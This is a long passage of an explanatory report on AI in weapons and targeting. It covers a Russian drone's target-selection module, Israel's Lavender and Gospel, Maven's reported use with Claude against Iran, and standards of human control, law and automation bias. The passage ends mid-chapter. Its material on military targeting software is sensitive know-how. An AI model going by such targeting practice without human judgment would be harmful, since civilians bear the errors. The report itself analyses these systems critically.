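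These findings are not equally strong. A missing antenna shows that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but the drone could have been flying to fixed coordinates rather than selecting a target. Terrain images are evidence of navigation. The case for target selection depends on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described publicly.

Kramer's newspaper checked part of the story. Ukrainian officials showed its reporters two similar drones that had failed to explode, the reporters photographed the module in each, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed a Jetson Orin. Meduza points out that the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Three other reports draw on Kramer's article: Meduza's, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), and Ruberry's *Fully autonomous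 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). All four accounts therefore rest on one investigation.

Bondar told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians, and called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The claim about experimentation is careful, because it is easier to establish than what the software did on one flight.

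Even if the investigators are right about everything, the drone is hard to classify. A person chose the filling station. If the whole station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, and the weapon was semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it. The flight probably falls between a guided missile strike and a true search, because the drone could choose only within a very small area.

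The software did not select the three people who died. Investigators say the drone was heading for tanks at a filling station and failed to get round a building. A pilot with a clear picture might have avoided the wall, so the absence of such a pilot may have led to these deaths, but the error was in flying the drone. People decided to attack a filling station in a city. Local air-defence officials say Russia has tried out autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at filling stations, and on military recruitment centres. Kramer found no clear explanation for the choice of these targets.

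The same module has turned up in other Russian weapons. The Insider reports that in August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence found one in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Its presence there is much weaker evidence of target selection, because a missile could use the module only to navigate. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia but cannot trace every unit resellers sell.

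### Software that proposes targets

Other systems choose targets without being weapons. A decision-support system sorts through phone records, images and other data and proposes targets to people, who decide whether to attack. An ordinary aircraft with a pilot on board may then carry out the strike.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza that recommend targets. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures, and Lavender marks individual people. The Israeli army has described the Gospel as a tool for producing targets quickly, with an analyst checking each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day during the 2021 war.

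Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It used signs such as sharing a messaging group with a known fighter or changing phones often. At one point early in the war, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

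According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred of these names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

If the sample was representative, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. The 90% figure is the share of Lavender's selections that were correct, so it already accounts for how rare militants are in the population, but it still depends on who counts as a militant. The officers said that the number of names changed with the score commanders required, and that demand for more targets lowered that score.

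The army disputed much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine every target independently. The army has therefore confirmed that the software exists, while the error rate and the 20 seconds are claims by insiders. Six officers who give similar accounts are more persuasive than one, but nobody outside the army has seen the sample or the records of approval.

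In both accounts a person approves each strike, but software can still do most of the selecting. Suppose a program scores a million people, rules out 999,000, and sends the other 1,000 names to a team of officers, who reject 50 and approve 950. The officers never see the people the program ruled out, so they cannot tell whether one of them was a better target. If they have only the data the program used, they are also likely to miss its mistakes.

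The situation would be completely different if an officer with time and separate sources treated a name as a lead and built a case from the beginning. The word "approve" can mean either that work or a glance at a screen.

The US military's main system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, video and other intelligence on one map, flags possible targets and helps staff match weapons to them. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February. She said people checked its results at every step.

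Bloomberg also published rare figures on accuracy. Soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. One targeting specialist said he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. These figures came from exercises with an early version, and image recognition has improved a great deal since, but they show that an army may adopt such a system for its speed while its soldiers are still more accurate.

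More data from real fighting should improve accuracy. The Insider describes Ukraine as Palantir's largest testing ground for military AI, and quotes Fedorov on an arrangement for partners to train their models on data from the war. Photographs of damaged, camouflaged and half-hidden vehicles provide what a classifier trained on clean images lacks, though they are less useful for judging who is a fighter.

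### Iran and the Gulf in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. US Central Command said it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Armed forces prepare most of an opening day's targets well in advance, so this rate does not show how quickly each target was chosen.

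In early March, The Washington Post, citing people familiar with the system, reported that Maven, which had Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance. A week later Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in a video statement that his forces were using AI tools. He did not name them, so the details of what Maven proposed rest on the newspaper's reporting. Cooper said the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when.

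One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 160 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry had traced the attack to old intelligence, which still showed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. The report did not establish that software had proposed the school, though many people suspected Maven. Outdated data could mislead an analyst in the same way as a program. Speed makes such an error more dangerous because a hurried reviewer is likely to skip checking whether a building has changed use.

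The drones that received the most attention in this war probably involved less machine selection than Maven did. Iran's Shahed attack drones usually fly to coordinates that a person enters before launch, and so does the similar American drone, LUCAS, as far as is publicly known. Air defences such as Patriot and Aegis can select targets in their automatic modes, but the forces that used them against these drones have not said how often their crews relied on those modes.

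### Why autonomous use is hard to prove

UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* points out that an autonomous drone looks just like any other. Someone watching an attack from the ground cannot see whether the drone has a pilot. Footage from the drone is hardly more informative, because a video may show the same box closing around a truck whether a pilot or a classifier marked it.

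A drone's wreckage provides more evidence, but each part of it is also consistent with a less autonomous weapon. The computer may have handled only navigation. A list of objects in the code shows what the drone could recognise, but a setting elsewhere may have required a pilot's consent before it attacked any of them. The operator may also have loaded a picture of one building before launch, in which case the drone was searching for a target that a person had already selected.

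A flight log would be far better evidence if it recorded when the drone locked on and when it last received a command. The explosion often destroys the drone's copy, and any other copy stays with the side that launched it. Most drones that survive intact are duds, and the enemy that recovers them has its own reasons to publish or withhold what it finds. Ukraine, for example, wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russia, so it has a motive to publicise the ones it finds, though this does not make its photographs false.

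These obstacles could hide autonomous attacks as easily as produce false reports of them. A drone that worked perfectly in 2024 would have left fragments, but no witnesses who knew its settings. Nobody knows how many such attacks there have been, or what share hit what the operators intended.

Physical evidence cannot show whether an analyst or a decision-support system proposed a target, because the bomb leaves the same crater either way. The armed forces may well have records of each proposal, how long an officer spent reviewing it and whether the officer rejected it, but neither Israel nor the United States has published its rejection rate.

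## How much human control is enough?

Few people would say an officer controlled an attack if he approved it after glancing at a name for 20 seconds. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have proposed several standards for what a person must do beyond giving approval. These are easiest to compare by what each requires before an attack, when people choose the weapon, the area and the target profile; during it, when someone may still be able to stop it; and afterwards, when someone has to answer for the result.

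### Meaningful human control

The group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy. Ministers had promised that weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted them to explain what that meant. It called for meaningful control over each individual attack, and later explained the word "meaningful" by describing two extremes. Almost everyone rejects a weapon that applies force with no human control. But a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts him, without understanding the situation, is not really in control either, and a bare promise of "human control" would allow that.

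In a 2016 paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes listed what human control involves. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. People must be able to exercise judgement in time and intervene if necessary, and someone must be accountable afterwards.

This list does not require a person to approve every shot. A weapon could select its own targets and still be under meaningful control if the attack covers a small enough area and a short enough time for the user to foresee what the weapon will hit. How strict the standard is therefore depends on what counts as an "individual" attack. If a commander can count six hours of searching over a whole district as one attack, the standard requires very little.

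Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, considers "meaningful" as ambiguous as the wording the American military uses. That is fair. Courts can apply a word like "reasonable" because thousands of cases have clarified what it means, but no court has yet ruled on "meaningful human control".

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to give the phrase a precise meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which control depends on whether a person's decision-making responds to reasons. Under this theory, a driver on an empty road is in control if she would have braked for a child.

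Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. "Tracking" means that the whole system of people, procedures and machines responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation. "Tracing" means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

A system meets the tracking condition if its attack changes when the relevant facts change. If a soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands, for example, the attack should stop, either because the software recognises the surrender or because an operator sees it and intervenes. A landmine fails this test. Tracing can fail even with a person at the controls. The Patriot crews of 2003 could stop a shot, but they had not been taught enough about how the software classified aircraft.

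Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon, so an unsupervised weapon could in principle meet both. A supervised weapon could still fail both if its supervisor is hurried. This makes the account more demanding than a rule about who presses the button, and harder to enforce. A tester would have to list the relevant reasons in advance, and commanders and civilians may disagree about which to include.

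### Directive 3000.09

The American standard is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first version aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", whether caused by human error, faulty code or enemy interference. Both versions require that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

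American officials deliberately chose the word "judgment" rather than "control". They say a commander who decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon has exercised judgment, even if nobody steers the weapon or approves its shots. They have also left "appropriate" vague. Tan cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats at the UN defended this vagueness, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the surroundings. In 2018 the government added that the level can differ between functions of the same weapon.

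The rules on testing are more concrete. A weapon has to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more instructions. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, the Pentagon has to test it again.

Some autonomous weapons need a senior review on top of the usual legal and technical checks. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that senior officials must approve these weapons before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both approvals. The under secretary for research also signs the first, and the under secretary for acquisition also signs the second. The table follows the 2023 text.

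| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon, such as a missile fired at a chosen tank | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship or base against incoming objects | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel against objects | No |
| Autonomous jammer or other non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon used against objects | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that selects people | Yes |
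| An approved autonomous weapon whose software, mission, surroundings or targets have changed substantially | Yes, again |
| Mines, cyber weapons and unarmed platforms | Outside the directive |

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a loitering munition needs no senior review if it only waits for the right moment to strike a target that a person has already selected.

The directive bans none of these weapons. It adds a layer of scrutiny, which, as Lawfare explains, many people inside and outside the Pentagon have mistaken for a ban. A former official whose office rewrote the policy said in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon had a secret stock of killer robots, while many of its own staff believed such weapons were forbidden.

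That belief may have been nearly as effective as a ban. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required it, or perhaps the deputy secretary of defense had waived it for "urgent military need". Programme managers may also have avoided the review because they expected to fail it. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report such waivers and to submit a yearly account of the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

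The 2023 revision clarified which weapons need review, added the exemption for defending uncrewed craft and tied the policy to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some of the new design and review requirements but criticised changes to the definitions. The Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels" unexplained.

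On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but there was no public record of a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would balance fast adoption against the risk that an enemy might trick a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians.

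The organisation that will use such weapons is advancing faster than the policy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo requires the Pentagon to propose a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the new command working by October.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to write much of the directive into law and fill some of its gaps. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's draft would require a way to supervise and interrupt each system, and records of the data and logic behind its target selection. It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. The near-miss reports could be the most useful part, since there is no public count of near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon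 to "maximize uses" of the technology.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves, because the software may soon decide what to strike. Their wider definition would still apply only where the software selects and engages targets without an operator, so it would exclude a program that proposes a thousand names for officers to approve, however quickly they approve them.

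### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the directive's flexibility became an issue between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, the Arms Control Association reported. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

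Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to help with research to make them more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. The Pentagon complained that a company was trying to dictate operational decisions.

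By their own accounts, the two sides wanted much the same thing for the time being but disagreed over who could change it. A fully autonomous weapon that passes the senior review complies with Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy at any time. A limit in the contract would last until Anthropic agreed to remove it. But the Pentagon had reason to worry about relying on a supplier that might object during a war.

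The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company sued in March, while American forces were reportedly still using Claude inside Maven to propose targets in Iran. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case.

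In his June memorandum, Trump took the Pentagon's side. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* described the feud as still going on then.

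The memorandum retains human control by requiring AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. But it leaves that control entirely to the government, and removes a check that a supplier could have used if it doubted a system's reliability.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think "control" is the wrong word. Bondar and Mande estimate that hitting one target with one small drone near the front in Ukraine takes three to six people: a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. At that rate, 1,000 drones attacking together would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. If each drone must have a person's constant attention, autonomy hardly reduces the number of people needed. Constant attention also becomes impossible when a jammer cuts the link, and jamming is often the reason for making a drone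 autonomous.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) build a proposal on this objection. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They prefer mission command, which many Western armies use with their own soldiers. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the desired result. Subordinates then decide how to achieve that result, within limits, while the commander follows their progress and remains responsible.

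The criticism applies less to Article 36's standard, which never required constant control, than to a rule that a person must approve every shot. A user can meet much of Article 36's standard by setting the area, duration and target profile before launch, which is close to what a commander does with a mission order.

The comparison with soldiers also has a weakness. Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to destroy the tanks blocking a bridge, and the tanks drive away before the lieutenant arrives. The lieutenant knows that the purpose was to open the bridge, and can leave the tanks alone or ask for new orders. A munition that has only the profile of a tank would keep searching for tanks. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, judging that machines satisfy several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A better machine might act on more of the commander's purpose,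 but someone would have to test whether it did so in situations the commander had not described.

| Standard | Before the attack | During the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The user understands the weapon and surroundings, and can foresee its effects | A person can judge in time and intervene if necessary | Someone is accountable |
| Tracking and tracing | Designers and users make the system respond to relevant reasons | It still responds when those reasons change, with or without a supervisor | Its actions lead back to someone who understood it |
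| Directive 3000.09 | Testing, training and, for some weapons, senior review | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or stops or asks | Commanders answer under existing law |
| Meaningful human command | The commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk | The commander follows progress without approving each step | The commander remains responsible |

### Does supervision work?

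All four standards rely on people to some extent, so it matters how well people supervise machines. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s. In Norman Mackworth's experiments for the Royal Air Force, volunteers watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The task was fairly similar to watching a radar screen or a quiet border, and the volunteers had no machine to rely on.

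Automation can make people less watchful. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer that pointed out events. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice 65% of the time. This tendency is called automation bias. Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a related simulator study, so it is not limited to novices.

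Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested people on simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants saw a quick series of images, each marked as an enemy or an ally, and then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile at it. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their minds. When it disagreed, they reversed their decision 58% of the time in the first experiment, with 135 people, and 67% in the second, with 423. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to not much better than chance.

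This effect could weaken a human veto. In the earlier example, a classifier marks 68 objects, 49 of them wrongly. A careful reviewer who would reject 90% of the wrong ones stops 44 and lets 5 through. If the reviewer reverses two-thirds of those rejections because the machine disagrees, the reviewer stops only about 15 and lets 34 through. Real operators have training and more information than a fading memory, so this exaggerates the effect for a good crew. It may be about right for a tired crew with no other source of information.

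In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined who is most at risk of automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied what they told participants about how well the adviser had been tested, and measured each participant's knowledge and experience of AI.

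Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence in themselves and the way the adviser was described also made a difference. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator worse by replacing distrust with too much trust. But the participants were members of the public doing an online task, and no lives depended on their answers.

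In a later study, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to account for their accuracy. This is a practical reason to keep records of each decision, even if no one is punished. Adding a second person is less promising, because the same researchers found that pairs did no better than individuals.

### What the public accepts

Public approval of a weapon is separate from whether anyone can supervise it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Taiwan, the United States and six in Europe). Respondents said how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from finding supply routes in satellite images to destroying enemy units.

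In every country, the least popular use was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, opposition was not overwhelming. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average for this system fell below the middle only in Britain, at 3.89. (The paper elsewhere gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale of 1 to 7 it is 4.)

People who thought AI was good for society were much more likely to support its military use. Believing that machines should never make life-and-death decisions hardly affected support for the six uses taken together. It reduced support for the fully autonomous system, but a favourable view of AI increased that support by much more.

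Survey answers about autonomous weapons depend heavily on the wording of the question. An earlier Ipsos survey for Stop Killer Robots asked about lethal autonomous weapons in war and found that 61% of respondents across 28 countries were opposed. Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system and suspect that moral objections would have counted for more if they had described an attack. Neither survey asked people to choose between a gun that shoots down missiles and a munition that searches a town.

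### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

The first case is a gun that defends one warship for ten minutes. The captain switches it to automatic when an attack seems likely, checks that no friendly aircraft are close, and keeps a trained sailor ready to stop it. This use can meet all the standards. The captain can foresee what the gun will fire at because it covers a small area for a short time. At sea, the decision to fire depends on little besides whether the object will hit the ship and whether anyone is on board, and the crew can deal with the second by keeping aircraft away. The directive does not require senior review for the gun.

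They accept it mainly because of what people do before the first shot, since the sailor has only seconds to veto and it would be unsafe to hold fire until the sailor responds.

A loitering munition that searches a district for armoured vehicles for six hours is under no such pressure. If it cannot identify a vehicle, it can fly on, and its owner loses only an opportunity to strike. If it flags six vehicles an hour, an operator has ten minutes to consider each one, and an arrangement in which the operator decides could meet every standard. If one operator oversees 20 such munitions, the time falls to 30 seconds per vehicle, and the experiments on automation bias become much more worrying.

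The standards give different results once the munition selects vehicles without a link to anyone. The directive would require senior review, but the reviewers could approve the munition if it had passed its tests. A supporter of meaningful human command could also accept it if the commander had set tight limits and took responsibility for the risk. Article 36's standard would probably rule it out, since nobody can foresee six hours of traffic in an inhabited district. The munition would also fail the tracking condition unless its software could recognise a crew climbing out to surrender or an ambulance pulling up alongside.

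Restricting the munition to air-defence radars in an empty desert would remove much of this disagreement. A shorter search would also help, but targets can move far even in 20 minutes. Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. At 30 km/h, the tanks could be up to 10 km away after 20 minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the swarm hunts them individually, it is unclear under the directive whether it is still attacking the "specific target group" that a person selected. The weapon counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if it is, but needs one if it is not, even though the drones, software and tanks are the same.

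## Do these weapons need new legal limits?

American policy determines whether that swarm needs a senior review, and the Pentagon can change that policy. International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to the swarm with or without the review and binds every side in a war. Apart from the treaties on mines, no IHL treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets, so states disagree about whether the general rules are enough.

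### What the law already demands

Most of the relevant rules are in the First Additional Protocol of 1977. The United States, Israel and India never joined it, but customary law binds every state to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars contribute by their nature. Other objects, such as a bridge that troops are about to cross or a hotel where they are sleeping, contribute only in certain circumstances. When the troops leave, the hotel is a civilian building again. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack a soldier who is surrendering or unconscious.

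Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two. Destroying the same tank may bring a large military advantage on the morning of an offensive and very little after a retreat.

Attackers must take practical steps, called precautions, to reduce harm to civilians. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) concludes that if a piloted drone is available and its pilot could stop the strike in time, these duties may require the commander to use it instead of an autonomous weapon.

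Article 36 of the Protocol also requires states to review new weapons. According to the ICRC, a state must repeat the review if machine learning later changes how the weapon selects or engages targets.

These rules mostly govern "attacks", and lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC holds that each strike is a separate attack, and that all of them begin when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last moment anyone can make a legal judgement. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time before it stops.

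Each additional strike makes it harder for a commander to foresee that every strike will hit a lawful target. If the commander can be 98% sure of any one strike, and errors are independent, the chance that all ten strikes in an operation hit lawful targets is 0.98^10, or about 82%. For fifty strikes, it is about 36%. The law requires reasonable foresight, not certainty, so these figures don't make a fifty-strike operation illegal, but they help explain why the ICRC wants to limit the number of strikes.

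### Can a commander judge in advance?

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine cannot judge whether a person is a lawful target. A man carrying rifles out of an army base is a lawful target while he does it if he means to supply the enemy, but not if he is simply a thief. Even a white flag is ambiguous. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium interpret it as surrender, while the United States and Canada interpret it as a wish to talk.

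Supporters reply that the machine does not have to make the judgement, because the commander makes it when setting the target profile, place and time. The ICRC accepts much of this, and insists that a person always decides to attack, even when people talk loosely about a machine "deciding". The two sides disagree mainly about which judgements will still be right when the weapon strikes.

Some judgments about targets remain correct for a long time. An enemy warship will still be a warship in six hours. The ICRC contrasts a target profile based on the sound and shape of a type of submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with one for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Fleeing families may be driving the same model. A soldier can also become unlawful to attack within seconds by being wounded, and no commander can predict that hours ahead for someone he has not seen.

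The proportionality rule gives a commander more latitude in assessing military advantage than in assessing civilian harm. If he sends several munitions against radars as part of a single attack on an air-defence system, the ICRC accepts that he may consider the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. He still has to estimate how many civilians will be near each radar, even though he may not know where the radars are.

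The reply therefore works well for some weapons, such as those that target radars at sea, but very poorly for others, such as those that target people in towns.

It also assumes that the commander knows what the weapon will do. The ICRC compares using a system whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain to "blind firing", and considers such weapons already unlawful. It lists machine learning as one likely cause of this opacity. A strict reading of "explain" would rule out almost every weapon with a trained classifier. But if the classifier stays fixed after training, thorough testing can show how often it makes mistakes in conditions like those of the tests. Crews can also misunderstand a hand-written program, as Patriot crews did in 2003. A rule requiring well-tested predictions of a weapon's effects seems more useful than one requiring an explanation for each output.

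### Who answers for a wrongful death?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. The designers may have warned that the machine would sometimes make bad choices, and if it learned from experience, they could not have predicted this one. The officer who launched it did not order the attack and could not have prevented it. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a machine would be unethical.

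His machine is far more independent than any weapon in this account. *Warfare* replies that today's systems are tools, and that it makes more sense to blame the person who switches one on than the tool. An officer who releases a weapon over a town without understanding it is at fault for releasing it, even if he could not have known which house it would hit.

An officer who trusted a properly tested weapon is much harder to convict, because the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and he had neither. States can still compensate the victims of their forces. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655. No member of the crew stood trial, although a person had turned the firing key. So autonomy did not create the gap in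 criminal responsibility.

Autonomy may widen the gap in responsibility by dividing the choice of target among more people. One person labels the training pictures, another sets the threshold, a third approves the tests and a fourth draws the search area. Blame then often falls on the operator closest to the accident, who may have had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this a "moral crumple zone". It happened to the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand. Rules could reduce the problem by requiring a named commander to answer for each use and a record of what that commander knew. Sparrow's argument is a good reason to adopt such rules but a weaker reason to ban a ship's gun.

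### Does death by algorithm deny dignity?

A killing can be lawful, accurate and fully accounted for, and still seem wrong because no person considered the life it ended. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised this possibility in a 2013 report. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further in July 2026, calling killing by machines without human control "morally repugnant" (Al-Monitor, 2026). In a statement to negotiators, Human Rights Watch cited the loss of dignity and algorithmic bias as reasons to ban systems that target people.

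Defenders of the weapons answer that killing in war was already impersonal. A gunner who shells a trench from 20 km away knows nothing about the men in it, and the shell can kill any of them. It is hard to see how dying this way gives a soldier more dignity than being killed by a munition that recognised his outline.

The gunner's officer chose that trench, while the user of an autonomous munition chose only a target profile and an area. This fairly small difference shrinks further if the munition searches only the trench, and it almost disappears if the gunners shell a whole valley for six hours.

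The dignity argument also supports a different rule from the one its supporters usually propose. If a machine should never kill a person nobody has considered, that rule protects the crew of a tank as much as a soldier on foot. Yet almost everyone who wants to protect the soldier would let the weapon attack the tank. They may have good reasons, since a tank is much easier to identify and its crew have armour and a gun, but those reasons concern distinction and risk rather than dignity.

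No experiment could settle the argument over dignity. It is still relevant to the law, because treaties have long referred to "the dictates of the public conscience", but states that don't share the intuition behind it have little reason to change their minds. The objection about bias is easier to test. A classifier trained on few images of disabled people might mistake a crutch for a rifle, and engineers could measure how often that happens and perhaps fix it.

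### Would war become easier to start?

In their first joint appeal, in 2023, Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that weapons that seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may lower the threshold for starting a conflict, according to the Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. They renewed the appeal in August 2026 and, as Common Dreams reported, criticised weapons that "make it easier to wage war".

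The same fact can count in favour of the weapons. A government that can defend a border without sending conscripts saves their lives, and a neighbour may be less likely to attack if it expects the border to be deadly. Losing a machine also does not always lead to war. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

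That drone had a remote pilot, which weakens the argument about lower thresholds. Remote control protects soldiers just as well as autonomy does, so a ban on autonomous weapons would leave most of the temptation to use force in place. A ban would matter more where jamming or a shortage of pilots makes remote control impossible.

Speed is a better reason to worry about autonomy in particular. If two fleets have both set their weapons to respond automatically, a false alarm on one side could lead to an exchange of fire before either admiral understood what had happened. In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems caused escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that this is possible, but not how likely it is, and nobody has comparable evidence from a real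 crisis. Governments could reduce the risk without a ban by agreeing to keep automatic modes off, or to use them only against incoming missiles, when rival forces are close together in peacetime.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

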